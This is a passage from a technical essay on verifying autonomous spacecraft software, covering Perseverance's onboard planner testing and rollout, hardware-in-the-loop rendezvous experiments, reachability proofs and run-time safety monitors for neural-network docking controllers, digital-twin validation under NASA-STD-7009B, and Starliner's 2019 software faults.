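The planner reschedules between 5 and 55 times a sol, and about 16 times on average. Even with only two possible outcomes at each of 16 rescheduling points, a sol could unfold in 2^16, or 65,536, ways. With three possible outcomes, it could unfold in more than 43 million ways.

Engineers tested earlier planning software for two Earth satellites, EO-1 and IPEX, mainly with scenarios. They ran the expected case, varied its parameters and then varied what happened during execution. Reich and Chien judged this insufficient for Perseverance because the rover is more complex, its environment varies more and its activities are harder to predict than an orbiter's. A simulated day can also end well without the tester knowing whether a particular safety rule ever came into play.

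The team therefore tested mainly one capability at a time, such as managing energy, heating equipment, waking and sleeping, handing over from one plan to the next, or working with the rover's fault protection. For each capability, engineers wrote a group of related test cases, called a verification activity. A matrix linked every requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it.

One of these tests used a chain of four activities, A to D. The tester made A fail and withheld the commands for C, so the planner could not schedule C. Under one rule, D could run only if C had finished, so the planner dropped D. Under another, D could run if C had finished or had never been scheduled, so D ran. Both results were correct, but an operator who chose the wrong rule could lose the rest of a day's work over one missing file. A test like this covers every plan with the same structure, whatever the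 four activities are.

The list of tests was also finite because the team limited what the planner could do. The designers replaced one heating calculation with a table lookup that always takes the same amount of time. They rejected a method for adjusting how far ahead the planner commits to activities, because the gain did not justify the extra code and testing. *Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists further features that JPL has left switched off because they were not useful enough to justify testing and introducing them.

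Mission teams similarly limited their daily checks. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, recall that the original idea was to simulate the whole "multiverse" of outcomes for each plan. The teams settled for simulating the most likely outcome and relying on constraints in the plan and fault responses aboard the rover for the rest. That is a sensible use of a short planning day, but a plan that passes has normally been checked against only one of the many ways the sol could go.

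### Why real plans replaced Monte Carlo testing

JPL dropped formal Monte Carlo testing of the planner, in which a simulation is run many times with values such as the duration of a drive or the temperature of a motor drawn at random from assumed ranges. Parjan and Gaines say most of the testing for the first release took place in spring 2022. Perseverance had been on Mars for over a year by then, so engineers could take plans the rover had already carried out, convert them to the new format and run them with the planner in control. Reich and Chien say Monte Carlo testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing, when no such plans existed.

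Real plans have an advantage over random draws because their temperatures, delays and battery levels occurred together on Mars, so nobody has to guess how strongly a cold morning and a slow drive are related. But recorded plans cover only conditions the rover has already met. The plans Parjan and Gaines describe come from sols 100 to 600, about three-quarters of a Martian year, when the rover followed the old fixed schedule. A Monte Carlo test could have tried rarer combinations, though only within the ranges its designers thought plausible. Dropping it was a reasonable saving for ordinary operations, but made the campaign a weaker test of rare events.

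### The results

The team completed 35 verification activities with 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. Engineers fixed some problems in the software and handled others by giving operators new rules. Reich and Chien count six anomalies discovered in flight. By 29 January 2025 the planner had executed 257 plans covering 429 sols, during which the rover drove 13 km and took four rock cores.

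Testing caught 59 of the 65 known faults, or 91%. The share of all faults caught would be lower if others have yet to come to light, and the figure counts a trivial problem as much as a dangerous one. Reich and Chien don't say how many problems each venue revealed, but most of the formal runs took place in WSTS, so software simulation may have revealed most of the 59. The campaign is good evidence that thorough testing finds dozens of faults before flight, but it doesn't show how many of them would have been missed without hardware.

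The flight record also supports a limited conclusion. The planner handled more than a year of real work, and no anomaly forced the mission to abandon it. But the 257 plans were not independent trials, because the same teams wrote them under the same rules for one rover. Determining how low a failure rate such a record can establish requires statistical analysis. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) extends the count to 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. The longer record adds more support for routine use than for use in conditions the rover has not met.

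Waldram analyses six anomalies in which activities failed, probably the same six. Splitting cases with more than one cause, he attributes three and a half to flaws in the heating data that ground teams prepare for the planner, one and a half to the flight software and one to a ground process. The heating data depended on new scripts and on manual reviews in which people made mistakes. The planner's code can pass its tests even if someone later gives the planner a wrong table, so hardware tests would catch such an error only if they used the same table. Waldram also counts 25 anomalies related more broadly to the new system. Far more of them came from problems caught on the ground, including in SSim, than from problems on the rover.

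The flights also showed that the ground model persistently predicts a lower battery charge than the rover has on Mars. Hazelrig and colleagues say JPL still has three power models that it has not reconciled. Operators work around the error by marking some activities as optional. The ground model leaves out the energy for these activities, and the rover carries them out only if it has enough. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully. Operators learned that the model underestimates the charge by comparing its predictions with the vehicle. This error mainly reduces the time available for science, whereas an overestimate could lead the rover to use up its battery reserve.

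### Release in stages

Waldram calls JPL's approach to introducing the planner "crawl, walk, run". It gave the software control in steps:

1. In July and November 2022, teams ran rehearsals on OPTIMISM. The second took them from planning through execution to a new round of planning, and included the first drive with the planner in control.
2. Between May and July 2023 the planner had three trials on Perseverance. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added communication sessions, sleep, waking and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner controlled the rover for a whole sol of real work.
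3. In August 2023, staff held a full rehearsal on OPTIMISM with realistic deadlines, procedures and tools. They used the data from one sol on the test rover to plan the next.
4. Regular use on Mars began on 5 October 2023. At first the planner could shift, stretch or shorten activities but had to keep them in order. A later release let it reorder them and add optional ones.

The rehearsals covered the whole chain of people, tools and software because some faults appear only when the parts work together, as Boeing learned from its Starliner capsule in 2019. The August rehearsal met all its listed objectives except continuous heating during the handover from one plan to the next, which it met only in part.

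Waldram saw the trials on Mars mainly as a way to confirm that the flight software worked on the rover, and therefore that the results of the earlier tests, most of them in software simulation, applied to flight. The three trials checked months of simulation against the real vehicle, and the first two used dummy activities to limit the damage if the simulation was wrong. So few trials could reveal only common faults, since a fault that occurs once in a hundred sols would probably not have appeared in any of them.

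JPL also prepared to return to the old master sequence if necessary. Hazelrig and colleagues list criteria for doing so, including planning shifts that stayed too long, gaps in command checking and any odd thermal behaviour in flight. The mission has gone back only for special periods, such as flight software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun disrupts communication with Mars. A fallback that operators already know makes a staged release much safer, but it would be harder to arrange for a system with no older version.

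### Real sensors in a simulated orbit

Perseverance's engineers brought in real parts by moving from one venue to another, and the last move replaced four simulated parts at once. At Stanford's Space Rendezvous Laboratory, Ahmed and colleagues built a set-up in which they can replace only the sensor. They use it to test navigation and control software for a servicing spacecraft that approaches another satellite. The test runs as a loop:

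1. A simulation calculates the true positions of the two spacecraft.
2. A sensor model turns these positions into a camera image or a satellite-navigation reading.
3. The software estimates where the target is and plans a manoeuvre.
4. The simulation applies the manoeuvre, updates the positions and starts again.

An engineer brings in hardware by changing one setting, which makes a testbed take over the second step. The software receives measurements in the same format either way, so any difference between two such runs starts with the measurements, not with a different orbit model or software version.

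Ahmed and colleagues ran one experiment on each of three testbeds. The first points a real camera at a small screen through lenses, so that stars and a distant satellite appear at the right angles. The second uses two robot arms to move a camera around a half-scale model of the target, with lamps that imitate sunlight and light reflected from Earth. The third generates navigation signals for real receivers. The team measured propellant use as delta-v, the total change in velocity that the manoeuvres produce.

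| Experiment | Position error, simulated sensor | Position error, real sensor | Delta-v, simulated sensor | Delta-v, real sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach from 75 km to 100 m, camera | 3.9 m at the last waypoint | 3.1 m at the last waypoint | 4.69 m/s | 4.75 m/s |
| Within about 10 m, camera | 4.6 cm on average | 12.5 cm on average | 5.78 mm/s | 6.91 mm/s |
| Within about 10 m, satellite navigation | 8.7 mm on average | 8.4 mm on average | 12.5 mm/s | 15.6 mm/s |

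In the long approach, the two runs had nearly the same totals, but their paths differed more than the totals indicate. Ahmed and colleagues report control errors, the distances between the planned and actual waypoints, of 24 metres with the simulated camera and 114 metres with the real one at the first waypoint, and 10 and 74 metres at the second. They describe these errors as similar, and distances of this size are harmless when the spacecraft are 25 to 50 km apart. A small difference in the position estimate also changed the timing of one manoeuvre, so the two runs followed different paths for a while.

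The largest difference in accuracy came from a learned system, a neural network that locates known points on the target during the close approach. Its developers had trained it on synthetic images, and the average position error almost tripled with a real camera. During the worst period, the target stood out less clearly from the background, and the network's estimates for some points became blurred or split between two places. The navigation software correctly increased its uncertainty estimate. But if a mission allowed an average error of 10 cm, the system would have passed with simulated images and failed with real ones.

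Satellite navigation was about equally accurate in both runs once the estimates had settled. With real receivers, the estimates took longer to settle and the software used 25% more delta-v, much of it in early manoeuvres based on poorer estimates.

Ahmed and colleagues ran each experiment once with simulated sensors and once with hardware, so some of the differences may be normal variation between runs. They also assumed that the thrusters carry out every command perfectly, and they left comparison with data from space to future work. The experiments show how sensitive the software is to the sensor model, but not how closely either version would match a real rendezvous.

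### The reply from the software side

Supporters of simulation point out that hardware is scarce and slow. JPL cannot run ten copies of its test rover, OPTIMISM, overnight, and the rover also has to be available when Perseverance has a problem. Wildfire smoke has even forced the test rover's team to leave the laboratory. Ahmed and colleagues concede that hardware testing is time-consuming, and they value simulation for finding faults that traditional hardware set-ups miss, such as a program running out of memory. Hazelrig and colleagues advise future missions that onboard autonomy requires a high-fidelity emulator of the flight software, even though their own team has a very capable test rover.

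Ground hardware also reproduces space conditions imperfectly. OPTIMISM needs thicker wheels than Perseverance because Earth's gravity is stronger. Engineers sometimes have to cool its electronics in the Californian summer, while Perseverance has to keep warm, so even tests with real thermal behaviour don't reproduce Martian cold. Gravity also affects the drilling test. If a 1,000-kilogram rover presses a drill into rock with a force of 300 newtons, the rock pushes back with a force equal to about 3% of the rover's weight on Earth but 8% on Mars. A rover that stays put on a slope in the Mars Yard could therefore be easier to dislodge on a similar slope in Jezero Crater.

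Stanford's testbeds have similar limits. The robot arms can separate the camera and target by only about six metres. In the long approach, the real camera photographs a computer-generated scene, so an error in that scene would affect both runs and the comparison would not reveal it. The testbed can also create faults that would not occur in orbit. In the neural network's worst period, part of the trouble came from a stray patch beside the target, left by imperfect processing of the testbed's background.

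These objections are a convincing case against testing every plan on hardware, but they do not show that simulation is enough on its own. The Stanford team could not have learned from rendered images alone how much worse its network performs with a real camera. A practical compromise is to use scarce hardware time to test the assumptions that matter most, then add the measured errors to the twin. If Stanford's engineers gave their simulated camera the same weaknesses as the real one, a thousand simulated approaches would be much better evidence than they are now, at least for the lighting and distances that the testbed can reproduce.

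## The case for resting safety on proofs and run-time limits

Even with a perfectly calibrated camera, a thousand simulated approaches would cover only a thousand cases. Hardware tests have the same limit, because each starts from a single state and follows a single path. Suppose four numbers describe a spacecraft's position and velocity in a plane, and engineers divide the range of each into 100 steps. That gives 100 million starting states, and a thousand tests would cover at most one in 100,000 of them.

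Testing one capability at a time, as JPL did with Perseverance's planner, does not solve the problem for a neural network, because a network has no readable rules that connect the untested cases to the tested ones. It may behave well in one region and badly in the next. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a network trained to dock one spacecraft with another. The network was safe in every run from one starting region, but nearly 5% of 1,000 runs that began on a circle 130 metres from the target were unsafe.

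Engineers who hold the third view therefore want guarantees for whole sets of conditions. Before flight, they try to prove that the controller cannot drive the spacecraft into an unsafe state from any starting state in a chosen region. In flight, they add run-time assurance, with a monitor between the controller and the thrusters.

### Proving that a network stays safe

A neural network controller reads the vehicle's state at regular intervals and outputs a command, such as a thrust in each direction. Engineers can check it with a method called reachability analysis:

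1. They choose a set of starting states, such as every position in a square 36 metres across, combined with every velocity up to a certain size.
2. Software calculates the range of commands that the network could output for any state in the set.
3. It combines these commands with a dynamics model, the equations for how the vehicle moves, and computes an enclosure that contains every state the vehicle could reach by the next step.
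4. It checks whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states. If not, it repeats the calculation from the new enclosure until the manoeuvre ends.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as:

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ, for every ε in E }

Here x is the state, F(x) the vehicle's natural motion, u(x) the network's command, B the effect of that command, and δ the length of the time step. The disturbance ε can take any value in the set E. If no enclosure touches the unsafe states, no accident is possible in the model from any state in the starting set, including those nobody tested.

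The enclosure has to contain every reachable state, but it may contain others too. Suppose a spacecraft starts between 99 and 101 metres from its target and coasts towards it at 0.30 to 0.32 metres per second. After ten seconds it is between 95.8 and 98 metres away. The simplest enclosure is a box that combines every distance in this range with every speed. The box includes a spacecraft 95.8 metres away moving at 0.30 metres per second, although only one moving at 0.32 could have come that close. The next step starts from the whole box, so impossible states lead to more impossible states, and the enclosure can grow until it reaches the unsafe region.

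Better shapes reduce the problem but cannot remove it. Kresse and colleagues point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems, so no algorithm can always give the right answer, and a failed proof is ambiguous. In one of their experiments, a simulated car avoided all obstacles in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three time steps. The tests may have missed a rare failure, or the enclosure may have been too loose. The team changed the car's steering in 39 small regions of the state space and obtained a proof for the new version, but they did not learn whether the original controller was dangerous.

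### The size of problem that proofs can handle

Researchers compare their verification tools every year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe 12 problems with neural network controllers. CORA, a tool developed at the Technical University of Munich, had these results on the three closest to spaceflight:

| Problem | Network | Length of manoeuvre | CORA's result |
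|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the attitude of a rotating body | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 3 seconds | Proved in 5 seconds |
| Bringing a quadrotor drone to a set height | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 seconds | Proved in 33 seconds |
| Docking in a plane | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 seconds | No proof after 95 seconds |

CORA's simulated docking runs looked stable, but the enclosure grew out of control. Akinwande and colleagues built a newer tool that splits hard cases into smaller ones and works on them in parallel. It completed the proof for the attitude problem in 3.5 seconds but not for the docking problem. CORA and two other tools also failed on the docking problem in the group's tests.

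Kresse and colleagues had more success by changing the controller. Theirs divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and outputs one fixed command in each, so the analysis does not have to approximate the network. They trained three such controllers and certified all of them until the spacecraft had docked, which took over 850 steps, compared with 40 in the competition. The analysis and any repairs took 15 to 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third had failed in about a quarter of test runs from the starting region, and the team repaired it by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

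Training can also make a proof easier. In the competition's robot navigation problem, which has two networks of the same size, CORA took 412 seconds for the network trained in the usual way and just over 2 seconds for the one trained on sets of states instead of single points. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis* makes the proof easier in a different way in its docking example, where a conventional controller provides most of the control and a network adds a correction.

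These results make proofs a realistic option for small controllers designed for verification. They are of little help with a language model that writes rover plans, because the model is vastly larger than any of these networks and its inputs and outputs are not short lists of numbers.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance avoids the need to analyse the network at all. At each time step, the system does the following:

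1. The learned controller reads the vehicle's state and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a simple model to predict where the command would take the vehicle.
3. If the vehicle could still stay within its limits from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor switches to a simple backup controller or makes the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe.

The third step needs care because a vehicle can be within its limits and already beyond saving. A car one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but at 100 kilometres an hour no amount of braking will help. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, therefore distinguish two sets of states. The admissible set contains every state that breaks no limit:

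S_φ = { s : φ_i(s) ≥ 0 for every i }

Each φ_i is a safety margin, such as the permitted speed minus the actual speed. The safe set S_h lies inside S_φ and meets a stricter condition:

for every s in S_h, there is a command u in U such that f(s, u) is in S_h

U is the set of available commands, and f is the model that gives the next state. A vehicle in S_h therefore always has a command that keeps it in S_h. Hamilton and colleagues print the condition with S_φ at the end instead of S_h, but that version would guarantee only one more safe step.

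A switching monitor uses the network's command, u_NN, when the predicted state f(s, u_NN) is in S_h, and the backup controller's command, u_b, otherwise. A correcting monitor searches for the permitted command closest to u_NN. Engineers can describe S_h with a formula in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check that the simulated states stay within the limits. Simulation is often easier to set up but takes more computing on board.

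*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for networks that steer satellites. It enforces 14 constraints at once, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. A human operator can change the limits or override the network with scripted commands. The programme evaluated the system in simulation on a hypothetical mission, so the results do not show how the monitor would perform in orbit.

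### The docking speed limit

Kerianne Hobbs and Kyle Dunlap, who worked on both the Air Force programme and the study by Hamilton and colleagues, use docking as a standard example. The active spacecraft has to slow down as it approaches its target. Hamilton and colleagues set the limit as:

v ≤ v_D + c·d

Here v is the speed relative to the target and d is the distance to it. The maximum docking speed v_D is 0.2 metres per second. The slope c is 2n, or 0.002054 per second, where n is the rate at which the target orbits the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second.

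At 100 metres, the limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 100, or about 0.405 metres per second. At 20 metres it is about 0.241.

The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms. If its thrusters can push with one newton in each direction, they can slow it at 0.083 m/s². Following the falling speed limit at 100 metres requires only about 0.0008 m/s², so the spacecraft has roughly a hundred times the braking force it needs there.

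Suppose the spacecraft is 100 metres from the target and closing at 0.40 metres per second when the network proposes a full second of thrust towards it. The spacecraft's speed would rise to 0.48 metres per second, exceeding the speed limit. A switching monitor would reject the command and let the backup controller brake. A correcting monitor would reduce the thrust to about 0.05 newtons, which would bring the spacecraft just up to the limit.

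A monitor can enforce a limit perfectly and still allow an accident if the limit is wrong. Hamilton and colleagues count a run as a crash if the spacecraft is within 20 metres of the target and moving faster than 0.2 metres per second, but their limit permits 0.241 metres per second at 20 metres. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) uses a later version of the limit that measures distance from the edge of the docking zone, so the permitted speed at the edge is exactly 0.2.

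The competition's docking problem uses the earlier limit, and it may be so hard partly because the fastest permitted start is close to that limit. In the corner of the starting region nearest the target, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second. The fastest permitted start is 0.396, so an enclosure that is too large by less than 0.01 metres per second can make the proof fail.

### Training with and without the monitor

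Engineers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in a simulation and receives rewards for good results. If a monitor corrects all dangerous actions during training, the network may never learn to avoid them itself.

Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 controllers, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm and monitor. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking in two or three dimensions. They then ran each trained controller 100 times with the monitor on and off. The table shows the share of successful dockings for one widely used training algorithm and a switching monitor that simulates its backup. In half of the set-ups, the network lost points during training whenever the monitor intervened.

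| Docking task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the networks came to depend heavily on the monitor, even with the penalty. In three dimensions, the networks trained with the penalty did equally well without the monitor. The results varied greatly with the random numbers used to start training, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that networks can come to depend on the monitor.

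Networks can also dock often while flying unsafely. The team trained some networks without the penalty, using a monitor that relied on a formula for the safe set. With the monitor switched off, these networks still docked in 83% of two-dimensional runs, but they broke a limit about 155 times in an average run of 230 steps. Networks trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs and broke a limit about once in 700 steps.

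Hamilton and colleagues got their most consistent results by training without a monitor and penalising broken limits directly. They recommend combining a monitor with a penalty when training has to be safe, as on real hardware. In a simulator, where crashes do no damage, the penalty alone is probably the better choice. The docking evidence for this advice comes mainly from one algorithm, because a second algorithm succeeded in fewer than 6% of runs under every set-up in the same two-dimensional test. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the rewards suited the first algorithm better.

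Two newer studies outside spaceflight support keeping the monitor during training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed it for a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadrotor, and the main performance measure fell by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. In *FAITH* (2026), a network performed its task worse if it had not trained with the safety filter that later corrected its actions. That filter is learned, so its safety rates of nearly 100% in two test environments do not guarantee safety.

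The studies are compatible because they address different needs. A network that will always fly with a monitor benefits from being trained with it. If the monitor might fail, engineers also need to know how the network behaves alone, since a network that has learned to rely on the monitor for braking provides no second layer of protection.

### What a proof assumes

A proof about a docking network applies only to the equations used in the proof. The usual docking equations are a first-order approximation of how two nearby spacecraft move in orbit, and they do not account for faults such as a stuck valve.

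Suppose a thruster jams open and pushes the spacecraft towards its target with one newton. The backup controller fires the opposite thruster, but the two forces cancel, so a spacecraft moving at 0.40 metres per second stays at that speed while the speed limit falls. It reaches the 20-metre docking zone 200 seconds later at twice the permitted docking speed. The monitor may have followed its instructions correctly throughout, because its model predicted that the backup would work.

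Proofs also depend on less obvious assumptions. Akinwande and colleagues analyse motion in separate time steps, so their enclosures do not cover the motion between steps. Kresse and colleagues enclose that motion too, so their guarantee is stronger. In the competition's docking problem, the network receives the exact position and velocity. A real spacecraft must estimate them, for example from camera images as in Stanford's experiments, and a proof would also have to cover the estimation errors.

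Some decisions have no simple safe set. Hobbs and colleagues could not express certain constraints, including fuel use, in the form their correcting monitor required, so they added a switching monitor for them. Choosing which fault to treat first is much harder. If a habitat loses part of its cooling and part of its oxygen supply, there may be time to repair only one before conditions become dangerous. Every available action may then break some limit, in which case the habitat is already outside S_h and the monitor has no safe command available. Engineers can rank the limits in advance, but they cannot derive the ranking from a proof because it is a judgement about people and equipment.

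Stopping is not always safe. A monitor that brakes the spacecraft whenever the situation is uncertain may prevent a collision during docking, but a spacecraft that interrupts its engine burn on arrival at Mars can fly past the planet. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety, meaning that something bad never happens, from liveness, meaning that something good eventually does. A docking spacecraft that never approaches its target satisfies safety but not liveness, because it never docks.

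### Disturbance bounds and the twin

Models are never exact, but a proof can allow for this by including a range of errors in the calculation. The set E in the reachability equation represents that range. The proof then covers every sequence of disturbances within the chosen bounds, including the worst.

An unknown acceleration of 0.001 metres per second squared, left uncorrected for 40 seconds, could change the spacecraft's speed by 0.04 metres per second and its position by 0.8 metres. If engineers allow for accelerations up to this size, the predicted speed at 100 metres would have to stay about 0.04 metres per second below the limit. Wider bounds cover more errors, but they enlarge the enclosure and make a proof harder. The competition's equations for docking and attitude control contain no disturbance term, so even the successful attitude proof assumes an exact model.

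This reply works for small errors, such as a slightly weak thruster or an imprecise mass, but not for the stuck valve. The valve produces an acceleration of 0.083 metres per second squared, as much as the opposing thruster can provide. If engineers included a disturbance that large in E, the spacecraft would have no braking power left to stay within the limit. They would need another thruster or a way to close the valve, because calculation alone cannot restore the braking power.

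A digital twin can supply both the dynamics model and the bounds on disturbances. Its latest estimates of the spacecraft's mass and thruster strength go into the model, and its past errors indicate how large the disturbances are. Engineers can then repeat the proof with current values, or check a new model and load it into the monitor.

A proof needs a definite limit on error, but the twin described earlier produces a probability distribution, so engineers have to choose a cutoff. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the limit is set at three standard deviations, about 0.27% of errors will fall outside it. Over 850 independent steps, the chance of at least one such error is about 90%. An error beyond the limit may be harmless, but it takes the spacecraft outside the conditions that the proof covers. With a limit of five standard deviations, the chance falls to about 0.05%, although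 real errors may not be normally distributed or independent.

Engineers can also have the monitor compare predictions with sensor readings during flight and switch to a more cautious mode when the difference exceeds the bound. For a docking spacecraft, this might mean retreating while it still has room. The check helps only if the vehicle detects the discrepancy early enough and the cautious mode still works. A bound estimated from routine manoeuvres may be too small for the conditions that lead to an accident.

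## Whether the twin is right in the situations that cause accidents

An error bound taken from routine manoeuvres holds in an emergency only if the twin's error stays about the same size when conditions change. Engineers can write the relation between a twin and the real vehicle as:

y(x) = m(x) + δ(x)

Here x stands for the conditions (the vehicle's state, surroundings and commands). The twin predicts m(x), the vehicle does y(x), and δ(x) is the model error. Because δ depends on x, no single figure can describe a twin's accuracy.

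Wheel slip is the share of the wheels' rolling distance that does not move the rover. Suppose a twin predicts 0.5% slip for every degree of slope, which matches the real ground up to 15 degrees. On steeper slopes the sand starts to give way, and each further degree adds 4.5 percentage points. At 20 degrees the twin predicts 10% slip, but the real slip is 30%. If the wheels roll 10 metres, the rover covers 7 metres instead of the predicted 9. Even a thousand drives on slopes of 15 degrees or less would not have revealed this error.

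### Where the error comes from

| Source of error | Example | Can telemetry correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The faded battery in the earlier example | Yes, if a sensor responds to that parameter |
| Missing physics | The twin has no equation for sand giving way | Not unless engineers change the model |
| Unrepresentative environment | The simulated ground is flatter than the real ground | Only once the vehicle gets there |
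| Mismatched configuration | The twin and the vehicle have different settings | Only if the vehicle has already used the setting |
| Timing | Two computers disagree about the time | Only if someone compares the clocks |

The update loop described earlier deals mainly with wrong parameters. When the model lacks the right physics, updating can make a prediction worse. Suppose a 12-kilogram spacecraft has a one-newton thruster at each end, and a small leak pushes it forwards with 0.1 newtons. Its twin has no term for leaks and uses one thrust value for both thrusters. When the spacecraft speeds up, the telemetry shows a force of 1.1 newtons, so the loop raises the thrust value to 1.1 and the error disappears. But when the spacecraft brakes, the leak works against the thruster and leaves only 0.9 newtons. From a speed of 0.40 metres per second, the twin predicts a stop within 0.87 metres, but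 the spacecraft needs 1.07 metres.

### Why routine agreement is weak evidence

In the slope example, the validation domain ends at 15 degrees. More drives within it make the team's estimate of the error there more precise, but they do not constrain the error at 20 degrees. Operators also keep vehicles away from dangerous conditions, so data are scarcest where a wrong prediction would do the most harm. A fault makes the problem worse because it changes the vehicle. If a wheel jams and the rover has to drag it, the rover drives differently from how it did during the years of telemetry collected with six working wheels.

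Testing every plan in the twin also changes which accidents remain. Suppose 20 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, and the twin catches 18 of them, passes the other two and is right about all the safe ones. It is then right about 99.8% of the plans. But the team fixes the 18, so every accident that still happens comes from a plan the twin got wrong. The check is still worth doing because it cuts the number of dangerous plans from 20 to two, but high overall accuracy is a poor measure of the remaining danger.

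Engineers can sometimes widen the validation domain, for example by driving a test rover up a steep bank of sand. Where they can't, the kind of model matters. The National Academies consider a twin built mainly from data appropriate when decisions fall largely within the conditions that the data represent. For predictions well beyond the data, they favour a twin built around a mathematical model and adjusted to fit the data. A curve fitted to gentle slopes may fail on a 20-degree slope, where physical laws such as the conservation of energy still hold. The twin's predictions can still be wrong if the model omits relevant physics.

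### How NASA grades a model's credibility

NASA has had a formal standard for this problem since 2008. It grew out of NASA's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During Columbia's last flight, engineers used a model to estimate the damage from a piece of foam, but the model's test data came from pieces hundreds of times smaller.

NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) contains 43 requirements. A programme rates how critical a model is by the consequences of the decision and how much the model influences it. By that logic, a twin needs stronger evidence if its results alone determine whether a plan goes to the vehicle than if a hardware test will check them.

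The standard then separates two assessments that the previous revision combined:

- The capability assessment concerns the model itself. It covers the origin of its data, its verification and validation, and the reviews and management of its development.
- The results assessment concerns a particular use of the model. It covers whether the use is suitable, where the inputs came from, how well the analysts have characterised the uncertainty and how robust the results are, along with reviews and management.

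This separation is useful because a model can be good in general but wrong for a particular job. A landing simulator that engineers have validated thoroughly over flat plains could score well for capability but badly for a landing in a crater.

Validation ratings under NASA-STD-7009B run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a 4 means all the model's outputs compare favourably with data from the real system across its full range of operation. A Mars rover's twin can hardly earn that rating for hazardous ground, because operators won't deliberately drive the rover into a sand trap to collect the data.

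ESRD, a simulation software company, describes the ratings as ordinal measures of process maturity. They rank the quality of evidence but do not measure error, so an operator who learns that a model has moved from 2 to 3 still does not know how many metres or degrees it may be off. The standard also sets no general pass mark. Each programme defines its own acceptance criteria, which a NASA technical authority must approve, and the standard applies to a programme only if its directives or contracts require it. The ratings are most useful for making a team state openly where its evidence is weak.

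A digital twin keeps changing after it is assessed, so its grades can become outdated. The National Academies found that traditional methods do not address all the validation problems that twins create. The committee lists checking twins when they extrapolate among the areas that need research, and says it is still an open question how far a twin can check itself automatically during operation.

The committee also found a lack of standards for reporting such checks in work that relies on AI, machine learning and empirical models, and too little attention to confidence in the outputs. When a twin is built from smaller twins, engineers have no adequate way to calculate how uncertainty in one part affects the whole. A power model and a thermal model might each be accurate to 5% in separate tests, but those figures do not give the combined twin's error when heat weakens the battery and the weak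 battery then cuts power to the heaters. NASA (2025) has added guidance on applying its standard to AI models to the standard's handbook, which may help with reporting but cannot supply data from conditions that no vehicle has met.

### Starliner's clock

On 20 December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) describes how onboard sequences controlled the flight. Each action had a trigger, such as the distance to the station, the altitude or the mission elapsed time.

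Starliner set its mission clock from the computer of its Atlas V rocket. It should have read the time during the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. According to NASA, a coding error made the capsule read it before the terminal count began, so the clock was wrong by about 11 hours.

About half an hour after liftoff, Starliner had to fire its engines to reach a stable orbit. Its clock was many hours ahead, so the software treated the moment as past and skipped the burn. Controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn, but radio problems delayed the commands. By the time Starliner was in a stable orbit, it had used too much propellant to reach the station, and it landed two days after launch.

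In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, describes the gap in testing. Boeing tested each segment of the mission separately because a single run from launch to docking would have taken over 25 hours. Its joint simulations with the rocket's manufacturer, United Launch Alliance, stopped when the capsule separated from the rocket, a few minutes too early to show the missed burn.

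Splitting a test hides errors that pass from one segment to the next. When engineers test a later segment alone, they have to supply its starting conditions, including the clock time. Boeing's engineers presumably supplied the correct time, so the later segments worked. In an end-to-end run, each segment starts from the previous segment's output, including any errors.

The existing simulation would have exposed the fault if it had run for longer, so a more detailed model of the capsule was unnecessary. Real hardware would not have helped in a test that stopped at the same moment. A run-time check might have worked. The planned separation time was known in advance, so a monitor could have compared it with the clock at separation and found the 11-hour difference. But somebody would first have had to suspect the clock, and Mulholland said the team had not recognised how sensitive the mission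 was to it.

### Starliner's thruster map

The missed burn led Boeing and NASA to review the rest of the flight software while Starliner was in orbit, and they found a more dangerous error. Before re-entry, the capsule drops its service module, which must then fire some of its thrusters to move clear of the crew. The module's propulsion controller needed one "jet map", a list linking commands to thrusters and valves, for the joined spacecraft and another for the module alone, but it had only the first. As a result, the module could have struck the crew capsule and damaged its heat shield.

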